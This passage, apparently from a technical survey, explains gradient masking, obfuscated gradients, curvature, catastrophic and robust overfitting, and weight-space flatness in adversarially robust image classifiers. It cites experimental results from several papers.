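Rounding can also hide the gradients of networks that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that the networks become extremely confident. For one image, a small residual network, ResNet-20, produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class was about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which rounded to zero, so the gradient was zero too. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about $10^{-16}$,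 and the gradient was nonzero.

Mahmood and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on bubbles that were clearly blank or filled, and another on a larger set that included borderline marks. They then attacked 1,000 clear bubbles with AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD, once using cross-entropy and once using the difference between the two logits. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
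|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear marks only | Logit difference | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| With borderline marks | Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the cross-entropy results can't be correct measures of robustness. With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, so no classifier can keep an accuracy of 100%. Robust accuracy also can't rise from 17% to 65% as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make the smaller changes.

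A zero gradient doesn't show whether a network is robust or fragile, and here the network with more zero gradients was the more robust of the two. In a separate test with ordinary PGD, the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks had a gradient of exactly zero at all 1,000 unaltered bubbles, yet it withstood the better attack up to 8/255. The ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks had a zero gradient at only 179 bubbles, and the better attack fooled it every time at 4/255.

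### Missing, random and unstable gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines nine defences from a 2018 conference and finds that seven relied on unusable gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The paper sorts unusable gradients into three kinds.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as the staircase in Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER. An attacker can get round that step with BPDA, which a later extension of CLEVER also uses.

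*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network on every evaluation. The paper's remedy, expectation over transformation (EoT), averages the gradient over many random draws. Suppose the average gradient has a norm of 1, and each draw adds a random vector of length 10. A single draw then has a norm of about 10 and points about 84 degrees away from the average gradient, so a histogram of single-draw norms would mostly reflect the randomness. Averaging 100 draws reduces the norm to about 1.4 and the angle to about 45 degrees.

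*Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise in very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it. If each of 100 adjustments multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 times its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows to almost 14,000 times its original size. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the adjustment leaves unchanged.

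A training method can also produce unusable gradients by accident. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) studied a method that protects the privacy of training data by limiting each example's effect on the weights and adding noise. With some settings on MNIST, most of the gradients inside the network were zero and the rest were extremely large, so an average over them describes neither group.

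Three of these private networks looked more robust than the ordinary one under the CW attack, which uses gradients. CW needed a perturbation of 1.34 to 1.82 to fool them on every image, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, reversed the ranking. With an L2 budget of 1, it fooled the private networks on 81% to 95% of images and the ordinary network on 19%.

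Some defences have gradients that change erratically from one point to the next, so averaging repeated gradient samples at a single point isn't enough. Eustratiadis also averages the gradient over random points around the image. Against six defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this reduced accuracy under 100-step PGD by a further 1.4 to 21 percentage points. One of the six, k-WTA, has no randomness but replaces ReLU with a discontinuous function. Its accuracy fell from 48.2% to 30.7%.

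The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence has several of these problems. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax adjusts the layers' scores and keeps the third highest. A tiny change to the image can change which layer supplies that score, which may be why the gradient is unreliable.

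*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* shows how much each obstacle contributed. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Starting with the third row, each row adds a technique to those in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Examples made with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
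| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The tests used only 100 images, but the fall is far too large to be sampling error. It also shows that AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of a randomised defence when run without adaptation. The network wasn't robust, but its gradients looked like those of a robust network. The defence had seemed credible partly because attacks on it produced recognisable pictures of the target class, as they do with adversarially trained networks.

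### The classifier trained by reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a classifier on CIFAR-10. It had slightly smaller gradients than the ordinary version and resisted PGD far better, but it had almost no advantage under other attacks. The attacks didn't all have the same budget, so their results aren't directly comparable.

The PGD figures are for an L2 budget of 7.0, which is very large. An L-infinity change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, and one of 16/255 at most 3.48. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2.0 can therefore reach every image that an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 can. The table lists Zou and colleagues' PGD results by the largest L2 change each attack could make.

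| PGD budget | Largest L2 change | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Reinforcement-learning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, L-infinity | 1.74 | 13.4 | 15.8 |
| 2.0, L2 | 2.0 | 17.6 | 69.1 |
| 16/255, L-infinity | 3.48 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| 3.5, L2 | 3.5 | 14.3 | 65.5 |
| 7.0, L2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 55.8 |

Accuracy does not fall steadily down both columns, as it would if every attack had found the adversarial examples available to it. The L2 attack with a budget of 3.5 left the reinforcement-learning network with 65.5% accuracy, although an L-infinity attack had shown that its true accuracy is at most 4.2%. The 55.8% therefore measures how often this version of PGD fails. The attack was too weak even for the ordinary network, whose true accuracy at that budget is at most 0.3%.

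A failed attack is also the better explanation for a larger network's high accuracy under attack. Under the same L2 attack, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy, and a pretrained one kept 67.6%. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, which they think learns smoother functions, but other researchers' ordinary ResNet-18s have zero accuracy under PGD at 8/255, a much smaller budget.

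Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%. Examples made on the reinforcement-learning network were much weaker and left the ordinary network with 48.5% accuracy. The comparison is fair because both sets of examples had the same L2 budget of 7.0.

The two networks also scored almost the same under AutoAttack. Under APGD-T, a version of PGD that targets particular wrong classes, the reinforcement-learning network scored 13.7% and the ordinary one 13.6%. Zou and colleagues give the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without naming a norm. The scores are close to those for L-infinity PGD at 8/255, so the budget was probably about that size, not an L2 budget of 7.0.

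The two networks also had similar scores under Square Attack, but these may not be independent evidence. AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, and the scores for its third attack, FAB, are identical to those for APGD-T throughout. If Zou and colleagues ran it this way, the Square Attack scores are the accuracy left after all four attacks. They still show that the two networks are about equally fragile, but not how well Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would do alone.

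Zou and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to gradients that are both small and unstable in direction. During the attack, the gradient norm was about 0.1 for the reinforcement-learning network and 0.6 for the ordinary one. The cosine similarity between successive gradients was about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network and 0.8 for the ordinary one. The unstable direction is the more convincing cause, because L2 PGD moves the same distance at each step however small the gradient is. A negative similarity means successive steps partly undo each other, as they would if the steps were too long.

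The gain was more reliable when reinforcement learning was combined with adversarial training. Under L-infinity PGD at 8/255, the combination had an accuracy of 38.5%, compared with 25.1% for adversarial training alone. Against adversarial examples made on the ordinary network, the accuracies were 30.9% and 9.5%. However, reinforcement learning took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, so the longer training may account for some of the gain. On CIFAR-100, the combination did slightly worse than adversarial training alone under one of AutoAttack's attacks and slightly better under the others.

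### When a large norm is the warning sign

A large gradient norm can be a sign of gradient masking, even though a small one is supposed to indicate robustness. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) reasons that if a defence withstands one-step attacks despite a large gradient, the loss must rise steeply at first and then fall again. Gomes tested this and other possible signs of masking on 25 CIFAR-10 networks.

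The table shows some of the results, with attacks at 8/255. Gradient clipping limits the size of the weight gradients during ordinary training, and Adversarial Interpolation is a published defence. Only the ratios between the norms matter here.

| Network | Mean norm, test | PGD accuracy, test (%) | AutoAttack accuracy, test (%) | Mean norm, training | AutoAttack accuracy, training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
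| Ordinary ResNet-18, 20 passes | 0.254 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 100 passes | 0.068 | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.101 | 11.5 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 0.742 | 0 | 0 | 0.5189 | 0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.0015 | 60.5 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 0.020 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.0049 | 61.0 |

The FGSM-trained network fits Gomes's argument. It classified 77% of test images correctly under FGSM, more than its 71% on unaltered images, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Its mean norm was 36 times that of the PGD-trained network.

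But the norm doesn't identify masking in general. Gradient clipping masks the gradient, but its mean norm lies between those of the two ordinary networks. Adversarial Interpolation also shows signs of masking, since its accuracy under AutoAttack is nearly half its accuracy under PGD, yet its norm is almost equal to the PGD-trained network's. A large norm suggests masking only if one already knows that the network resists one-step attacks, and running those attacks takes no more computation than measuring the norm.

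The gradient norm also doesn't predict robustness among these networks. Five of the 25 had mean norms between 0.020 and 0.025 on test images, but their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 10% to 39%. The network with the lowest accuracy had been trained with a penalty on the gradients of its logits.

On training images, the ranking by norm is the reverse of what the gradient explanation predicts. The two ordinary ResNet-18s had norms 7 and 49 times smaller than the PGD-trained network's, but AutoAttack fooled them on every image and the PGD-trained network on only 39%. The ordinary networks classified all of their training images correctly, and probably with very high confidence, so their small norms are an example of the logit-scaling effect in real networks. The same effect may explain why the standard ResNet-50 had a mean norm of 0.030 on the 25 ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack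 still succeeded.

### Checks to run alongside the norm

A gradient norm is easier to interpret after removing the effect of the logits' scale. The simplest way is to replace the loss with the margin $m(x)$ and calculate

$$\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_q} ,$$

where $q$ marks the dual norm. In the linear example, this gives 2 for every multiplier, which is the true distance to the boundary. Dividing the loss gradient by the margin does not work, because the result still shrinks from 0.25 to about a billionth as $a$ rises from 0.01 to 10. In a deep network, the ratio is only a first-order estimate of the distance, and an attack has to confirm it.

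The attack also needs a loss that doesn't vanish when the network is confident. Croce and Hein's scale-free loss, the difference of logits ratio, is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, it equals −0.5. With only two classes there is no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues used the numerator alone. That avoids the softmax, but Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask even a plain logit difference. In Gomes's tests, GAIRAT had an accuracy of 66.5% under cross-entropy PGD and 58.5% under AutoAttack, which includes the scale-free loss.

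Attacks that don't use the network's own gradients are a further test. If examples transferred from another network, or a gradient-free attack, fool the network more often than PGD does at the same budget, PGD has failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that randomly sampling 100,000 or more points shouldn't find an adversarial example where a gradient attack found none.

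These tests can expose masking but can't rule it out, since a gradient-free attack may also be weak. Gomes used one called SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random changes to the image. Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy was 73.0% under SPSA and 73.5% under PGD, so SPSA would have seemed to confirm the PGD result. But AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 39.0%. The gradient-clipped network's accuracy was 41% under SPSA and 0% under AutoAttack.

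Larger budgets were an easier way to reveal the problem with Adversarial Interpolation. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, while the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 29.5% to 8.0%. With no limit, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so any attack that leaves accuracy above chance isn't working properly. PGD without a limit still left Adversarial Interpolation with 4% accuracy. Results for different norms should also be consistent with one another, but the reinforcement-learning results were not.

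If a one-step attack does better than PGD, PGD is probably stuck. If PGD does far better than a one-step attack, as it did on the FGSM-trained network, the gradient at the image gives a poor attack direction. For a random defence, the attacker should also average over enough draws that adding more no longer lowers accuracy.

The attack also needs testing on a network known to be vulnerable. The re-evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" retrained the network's last layer so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find one each time, but the attack from the defence's original evaluation found one for only 60% of images.

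An attack can also be too strong if it exceeds the perturbation limit. The first version of that re-evaluation ran its attack in stages and measured each stage's limit from the previous stage's result, which allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. The corrected PGD attack saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program tests them on the original defence.

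## Curvature and what a gradient at one point misses

The gradient at an image predicts the loss accurately only near that image. How far the prediction holds depends on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves.

### The second-order term

The Taylor expansion behind the first-order formula has a further term:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

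Here $g$ is the input gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Doubling the perturbation doubles the gradient term but quadruples the curvature term, so curvature matters more for larger perturbations.

A loss can have zero gradient at the image and still rise steeply within the budget. Suppose the loss at distance $t$ from an image is $0.1 + 1000t^2$ and the budget is 0.03. The first-order formula predicts no rise, but at the edge of the budget the slope is 60 and the loss is 1.0. A two-class network would misclassify the image beyond a distance of about 0.024, where the loss passes $\log 2$. FGSM would leave this image unchanged because the sign of zero is zero, but PGD from a random starting point would have a nonzero gradient to follow from its first step.

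With more than one pixel, curvature can also make the gradient a bad guide to which direction raises the loss. For example, the loss might have a gradient of 1 in each of two pixels, a mixed second derivative of −100 and no other curvature. With a budget of 0.03, FGSM raises both pixels. The gradient term adds 0.06 and the curvature term subtracts 0.09, so the attack lowers the loss by 0.03. Raising one pixel and lowering the other cancels the gradient term and raises the loss by 0.09. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, call this gradient conflict and consider it common in practice.

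The Hessian at an image also misses the abrupt changes of slope between the linear pieces of a ReLU network. The logits are exactly linear within each piece, so all the curvature there comes from the softmax. Li and Spratling acknowledge this problem and ran extra experiments to check that the Hessian still tracks curvature in such networks. Like the gradient, the curvature from the softmax shrinks as the network becomes confident. In the earlier linear classifier, multiplying the logits by ten reduces the curvature from 0.105 to about 0.0000002.

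### Training against curvature

In 2018, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed CURE, a training penalty on curvature. The Hessian for one CIFAR-10 image has 9.4 million entries, so CURE instead compares the gradient at the image with the gradient one step away in a direction like FGSM's. The difference is roughly the Hessian multiplied by the step. In the quadratic example, a gradient penalty at the image would be zero, but the gradient changes by 60 over a step of 0.03, and CURE would penalise that change.

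Chongli Qin and colleagues introduced local linearity regularisation (LLR) in 2019. It searches within the perturbation budget for the point where the loss differs most from its first-order approximation, then penalises that difference together with the size of the gradient. The difference, which is 0.9 in the quadratic example, corresponds to $\omega(\epsilon)$ in Finlay and Oberman's bound, so LLR acts on two of their three conditions for robustness.

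Li and Spratling compared several such penalties on CIFAR-10, adding each one to adversarial training with either a one-step or a ten-step attack. GradAlign, which Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed in 2020, penalises changes in the gradient's direction between an image and a random nearby point. AdvLC, Li and Spratling's own method, penalises the largest differences between the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy. The table gives the mean L1 gradient norm on test images, a curvature measure based on the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, all at the end of training.

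| Added penalty | Gradient, one-step | Curvature, one-step | Robust accuracy, one-step (%) | Gradient, ten-step | Curvature, ten-step | Robust accuracy, ten-step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 0.230 | 34.2 | 30.9 | 0.117 | 40.4 |
| Squared gradient norm | 25.0 | 0.059 | 36.0 | 21.2 | 0.051 | 41.9 |
| CURE | 18.9 | 0.018 | 39.3 | 17.9 | 0.020 | 42.4 |
| GradAlign | 34.5 | 0.074 | 34.0 | 28.3 | 0.063 | 39.0 |
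| AdvLC | 20.1 | 0.049 | 42.7 | 18.0 | 0.033 | 45.1 |

An ordinary network had a gradient norm of 276, a curvature of 17.2 and no robust accuracy, so both measures clearly separate defended networks from undefended ones. They are much less useful for ranking the defended networks. CURE gave the smallest gradients and the lowest curvature in both groups, yet the AdvLC networks were about three points more robust. GradAlign cut curvature by a factor of three with the one-step attack and almost two with the ten-step attack, but robust accuracy fell slightly both times. Neither measure includes the margin, which may explain some of the mismatch.

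### From the image to the attacked copy

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that their penalised and adversarially trained transformers had the same mean L2 gradient norm but differed by 4.5 points in robust accuracy. They looked for the reason in second-order measurements, which are more meaningful here than for a ReLU network because the transformers use a smooth activation.

Normalised curvature is the spectral norm of the Hessian divided by the L2 norm of the gradient. The linearity error is measured at a random point between two random perturbations. It is the squared difference between the loss there and the value given by linear interpolation.

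| Training | Mean Hessian norm | Mean normalised curvature | Mean linearity error (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | 3,550 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 0.79 | 2.15 | 18.6 |
| Three-step PGD | 0.75 | 2.17 | 8.2 |

Penalising the gradient at the image therefore also removed nearly all of the curvature there. The two defended networks are almost the same at that point, although the Hessian norm varies more between images in the penalised one. Only the linearity error, which is measured at points throughout the perturbation budget, is lower in the adversarially trained network.

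A normalised curvature of about 2 is low, but not low enough to make the loss linear over the whole budget. The curvature term can be as large as the gradient term at an L2 distance of 2 divided by the normalised curvature. That distance is about 0.93 for the defended networks, but shifting every pixel value by 4/255 moves an image by 6.1. If the measurements refer to standardised pixels, the 0.93 distance is even shorter. Curvature may not reach this worst case in the direction of an attack, but measurements at the image can't rule it out.

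Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore moved 1,000 images in a straight line towards copies altered by a five-step PGD attack, and measured the loss, the L1 gradient norm and the normalised curvature along the way. The ordinary network's loss soon passed 6.9, the loss of a uniform guess. The two defended networks had similar gradient norms at the start. Both norms then rose well above their initial values, but the penalised network's rose faster. The penalised network's curvature also spiked a short way from the image. Its loss was lower than the adversarially trained network's very close to the image, but higher further out.

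This is the most direct evidence for why the penalty falls short of adversarial training. The penalty acts on the slope at the image, where the two networks match. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network overfits to unaltered images. The curvature estimates along the path are rough because they come from only two rounds of an iterative calculation. The losses and gradient norms don't depend on that calculation, and they lead to the same conclusion.

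Applying the penalty away from the image helped a little. Ten more passes of training with the penalty on randomly perturbed images raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. One pass with the penalty on attacked images, starting from the adversarially trained network, raised it from 56.1% to 56.5%. The second experiment didn't start from the penalised network, so it doesn't show whether moving the penalty would have closed the gap.

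### Catastrophic overfitting

Curvature causes the most harm in training that relies on one-step attacks. The FGSM-trained transformer suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy under the one-step attack used for training stays high or rises.

A one-dimensional example shows how training can reward the collapse. Let the loss at distance $t$ along the FGSM direction be $0.1 + 4000\,t\,(0.03 - t)$, with a budget of 0.03. The slope at the image is 120, so the first-order formula predicts a rise of 3.6. But FGSM steps straight to the edge of the budget, where the loss is back at 0.1, so training on that point does not penalize the higher loss in between. The loss peaks at 1.0 halfway to the edge, and PGD finds this peak because it takes smaller steps.

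Earlier researchers had blamed the collapse on the fixed length of the FGSM step and added a random starting point to vary it. According to Li and Spratling, Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the direction of the perturbation matters more than its length, and that both random starts and two-step PGD training still fail with a larger budget or longer training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalty targets the direction. In the example, the gradient is 120 at the image and −120 at the edge of the budget, so the cosine similarity is −1 and the penalty is highest. Unlike CURE, GradAlign does not penalise a gradient that grows without changing direction. This may be why it is better at preventing collapse than at raising the robustness of a network that wasn't going to collapse.

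Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, observe that the collapse is common with L-infinity attacks and rare with L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, one-step training at 8/255 in L-infinity collapsed as the gradient norm rose, while training at 32/255 in L2 remained stable. A gradient-norm histogram would therefore have shifted upward during the collapse, and comparing it with earlier histograms from the same run could have given a warning.

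They attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated on few pixels, and measure concentration with

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 ,$$

which is roughly the number of pixel values that matter. It equals 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 gradient with entries of equal magnitude. If 100 equal entries dominate, it is about 100, and the FGSM step points some 80 degrees away from the gradient, because FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget however small its entry is. Mehouachi and Jabari's remedy is to train with an Lp attack and choose a lower $p$ when the gradient is more concentrated. They report competitive robustness without added noise or a separate penalty.

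However, the comparison between norms also changes the length of the perturbation. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, about 14 times the L2 budget used in the comparison. With the same numerical budget, lowering $p$ shortens the step as well as redirecting it. The loss has less room to curve over a shorter step, so some of the stability may come from the step's length rather than from concentration.

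Sparse attacks, which may change only a few pixels but by any amount, produce a different kind of collapse. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, allowed changes to 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training on 20-step attacks and 0.0% after training on one-step attacks.

Zhong and colleagues then moved images towards the one-step adversarial examples. Accuracy was 77.5% on the unaltered images, 69.1% a fifth of the way along and 90.4% at the end. It falls and then rises, as in the one-dimensional example, but the dip is far too shallow to explain a robust accuracy of zero. The stronger attack succeeds by changing different pixels. The researchers conclude that one-step sparse attacks choose the wrong pixels to change, and they found GradAlign and adjustments to the step size ineffective or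 insufficient. Their remedy, which uses softened labels and a loss that balances ordinary and robust accuracy, smooths the training loss as a function of the weights, not the inputs.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step adversarial training rarely collapses, but it has a slower problem called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images while falling on test images, usually starting around the first learning-rate cut. In Li and Spratling's ten-step PGD runs, robust test accuracy peaked at 46.5% and ended at 40.4%.

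They trace part of the problem to the loss on unaltered images, which adversarial training also minimises. Subtracting a fraction of that loss from the training objective narrowed the gap between training and test loss under attack, and subtracting a larger fraction narrowed it more. Adding a squared gradient penalty to ordinary training also narrowed the gap.

The rest of their explanation is a feedback loop. As the loss surface becomes more curved, gradient-based attacks find weaker adversarial examples, and training on weaker examples does less to keep the surface smooth. Li and Spratling scored each training attack by dividing the rise in loss it caused by the rise that 50-step PGD caused. This score fell throughout training as curvature grew.

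A correlation can't show which change came first, so they also ran an experiment. They took strong PGD perturbations, weakened them by shrinking them or reversing the signs of some entries, and trained a robust network on them for one pass. Weaker perturbations led to higher curvature. Attacks were less effective on the more curved networks, and FGSM lost more effectiveness than ten-step PGD. These results support both halves of the loop, but the experiment covered only one pass of training, which normally takes a hundred.

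### Hessian eigenvalues as evidence of robustness

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the usual adversarial training loss with an upper bound on it. Let $z$ be the logits at the image and $z'$ the logits at its attacked copy. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its second derivative in any direction is at most one half, so

$$L(z') \le L(z) + (z' - z)\cdot\nabla_z L(z) + \tfrac14\|z' - z\|_2^2 .$$

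For example, suppose an attack changes the logits from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the first class is correct. The three terms on the right are 0.31, 0.54 and 0.50, which give a bound of 1.35. The true loss under attack is 1.31. Minimising the bound makes the network keep its logits steady under attack. But the bound applies only to the perturbation the training attack found, so it doesn't certify the loss for other perturbations within the budget.

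On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using the bound throughout training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.2% to 41.5% for the one-step method FGSM-CKPT, and from 48.3% to 49.9% for ten-step PGD training. With FGSM-RS, which adds a random start, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.5%. You and Lee attribute the drop to the poor adversarial examples that FGSM-RS produces, because smoothing the loss around a misleading perturbation doesn't help against a better one.

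You and Lee also computed the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian at 1,000 test images and found generally smaller values with the bound, which they take as evidence that a flatter loss made the networks more robust. But the bound changes the logits, the margins and the network's confidence as well as the curvature, so the eigenvalues can't show which change made the networks more robust. In a ReLU network such as this one, the eigenvalues would tend to fall as confidence on correct answers rises, regardless of what happens to the decision boundary, so the AutoAttack results are better evidence of robustness.

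### Flatness over the weights

The loss can also be flat or sharp as a function of the weights. For logistic regression, if $s$ is the probability of the wrong class, the largest curvature is $s(1-s)\|w\|_2^2$ over the inputs and $s(1-s)\|x\|_2^2$ over the weights. Both depend on the model's confidence through $s(1-s)$, but the input curvature otherwise depends on the weights and the weight curvature on the image.

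Yamada and colleagues derived their result that adversarial training sharpens the weight loss landscape from a Hessian whose non-zero eigenvalues are proportional to the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the weight vector. The proof assumes that the loss is at its minimum for every training point separately. With finite weights, this requires

$$\frac{w}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{y\,x}{\|\delta\|_2} .$$

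The left side has length 1, so the perturbation must be as long as the image, which is enough to erase it. The theorem therefore covers only an extreme case and can't be used to strictly compare two budgets on the same images. In the ResNet18 experiments, which are more relevant to practice, larger training perturbations also widened the gap between training and test performance.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared adversarially trained networks with one another. They randomly changed each layer's weights by up to half the layer's norm and measured how much the loss under attack rose. Across many training methods on CIFAR-10, networks with a smaller rise had a lower loss under attack on test images, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.54 when they used the worst change of weights instead of a random one.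 These results are consistent with Yamada and colleagues' finding, because adversarial training can sharpen the landscape overall even if the flatter of two adversarially trained networks has the lower loss under attack.

Sharpness is less closely linked to the error rate than to the loss. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less confident answers, reduced the measured sharpness from 1.21 to 0.65, but reduced the error rate under AutoAttack only from 62.8% to 61.2%. The flattest of the listed networks had a sharpness of 0.28 and an error rate of 58.6%, while one trained with extra unlabelled images was slightly sharper, at 0.32, but had a lower error rate of 48.9%.

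Stutz and colleagues measured flatness relative to the size of the weights because raw Hessian eigenvalues are easy to manipulate. Rescaling one network's weights changed its largest eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting its robustness. They also warn against expecting flatness of the ordinary loss, as opposed to the loss under attack, to track robustness.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, try to connect the ordinary loss's flatness over the weights to robustness over the inputs. They split the network into a feature extractor and a last layer with weights $w$. A change in the features has the same effect on the logits as a suitable change in $w$, so flatness over $w$ limits how fast the loss can rise as the features move. Their measure of sharpness is

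$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) ,$$

where $\phi$ is the vector of features and $p_j$ the predicted probabilities. For inputs of norm at most 1, a feature extractor with Lipschitz constant $K$, features of norm at least $r$, $k$ classes and $m$ features, they prove that an L2 perturbation of size $\rho$ raises the loss by at most

$$\frac{\rho^2 K^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\rho^3 K^6}{24r^3}\,km .$$

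The second term remains even if $\kappa$ is zero. With $K = 10$, $r = 1$, ten classes and 512 features, a perfectly flat last layer guarantees that the loss rises by at most 0.1 only within a radius of 0.0008. Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound to be tight, but it shows that flatness can't replace a limit on the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor. They swap two coefficients when solving the inequality for the safe radius, so their explicit formula is less reliable than the inequality itself.

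The inequality also leaves out a first-order term by assuming that the last layer's weight gradient is zero at the individual image. For cross-entropy, the gradient is zero only when the network is completely certain of the correct class, and then $\kappa$ is zero too. At any realistic level of confidence the gradient term remains, as it does in the more general inequality this one is derived from, so flatness limits only the second-order part of the rise.

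Their experiments show that flatness over the weights can have little to do with the decision boundary. They multiplied the last layer's weights by a constant, which is nearly the same as rescaling the logits. Multiplying by 100 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 93%, but adversarial examples made on the original network still fooled the rescaled one every time. For a single image, the loss of a strongly rescaled network stayed almost constant along the attack path and then rose sharply.

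Walter and colleagues also tracked $\kappa$ during PGD attacks on the original network. It peaked near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. They call the flat region on the far side the "Uncanny Valley". The formula for $\kappa$ explains the fall. With two classes, the sum of $p_j(1-p_j)$ is 0.5 when the classes tie and 0.02 when the network gives either class a probability of 0.99, so the measure is the same for a confident wrong answer as for a confident correct one.

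An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had flat regions around its images about 20 times as wide as those of the ordinary network. But it was slightly sharper when measured by the curvature of its last layer, about 1.0 compared with 0.6. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.
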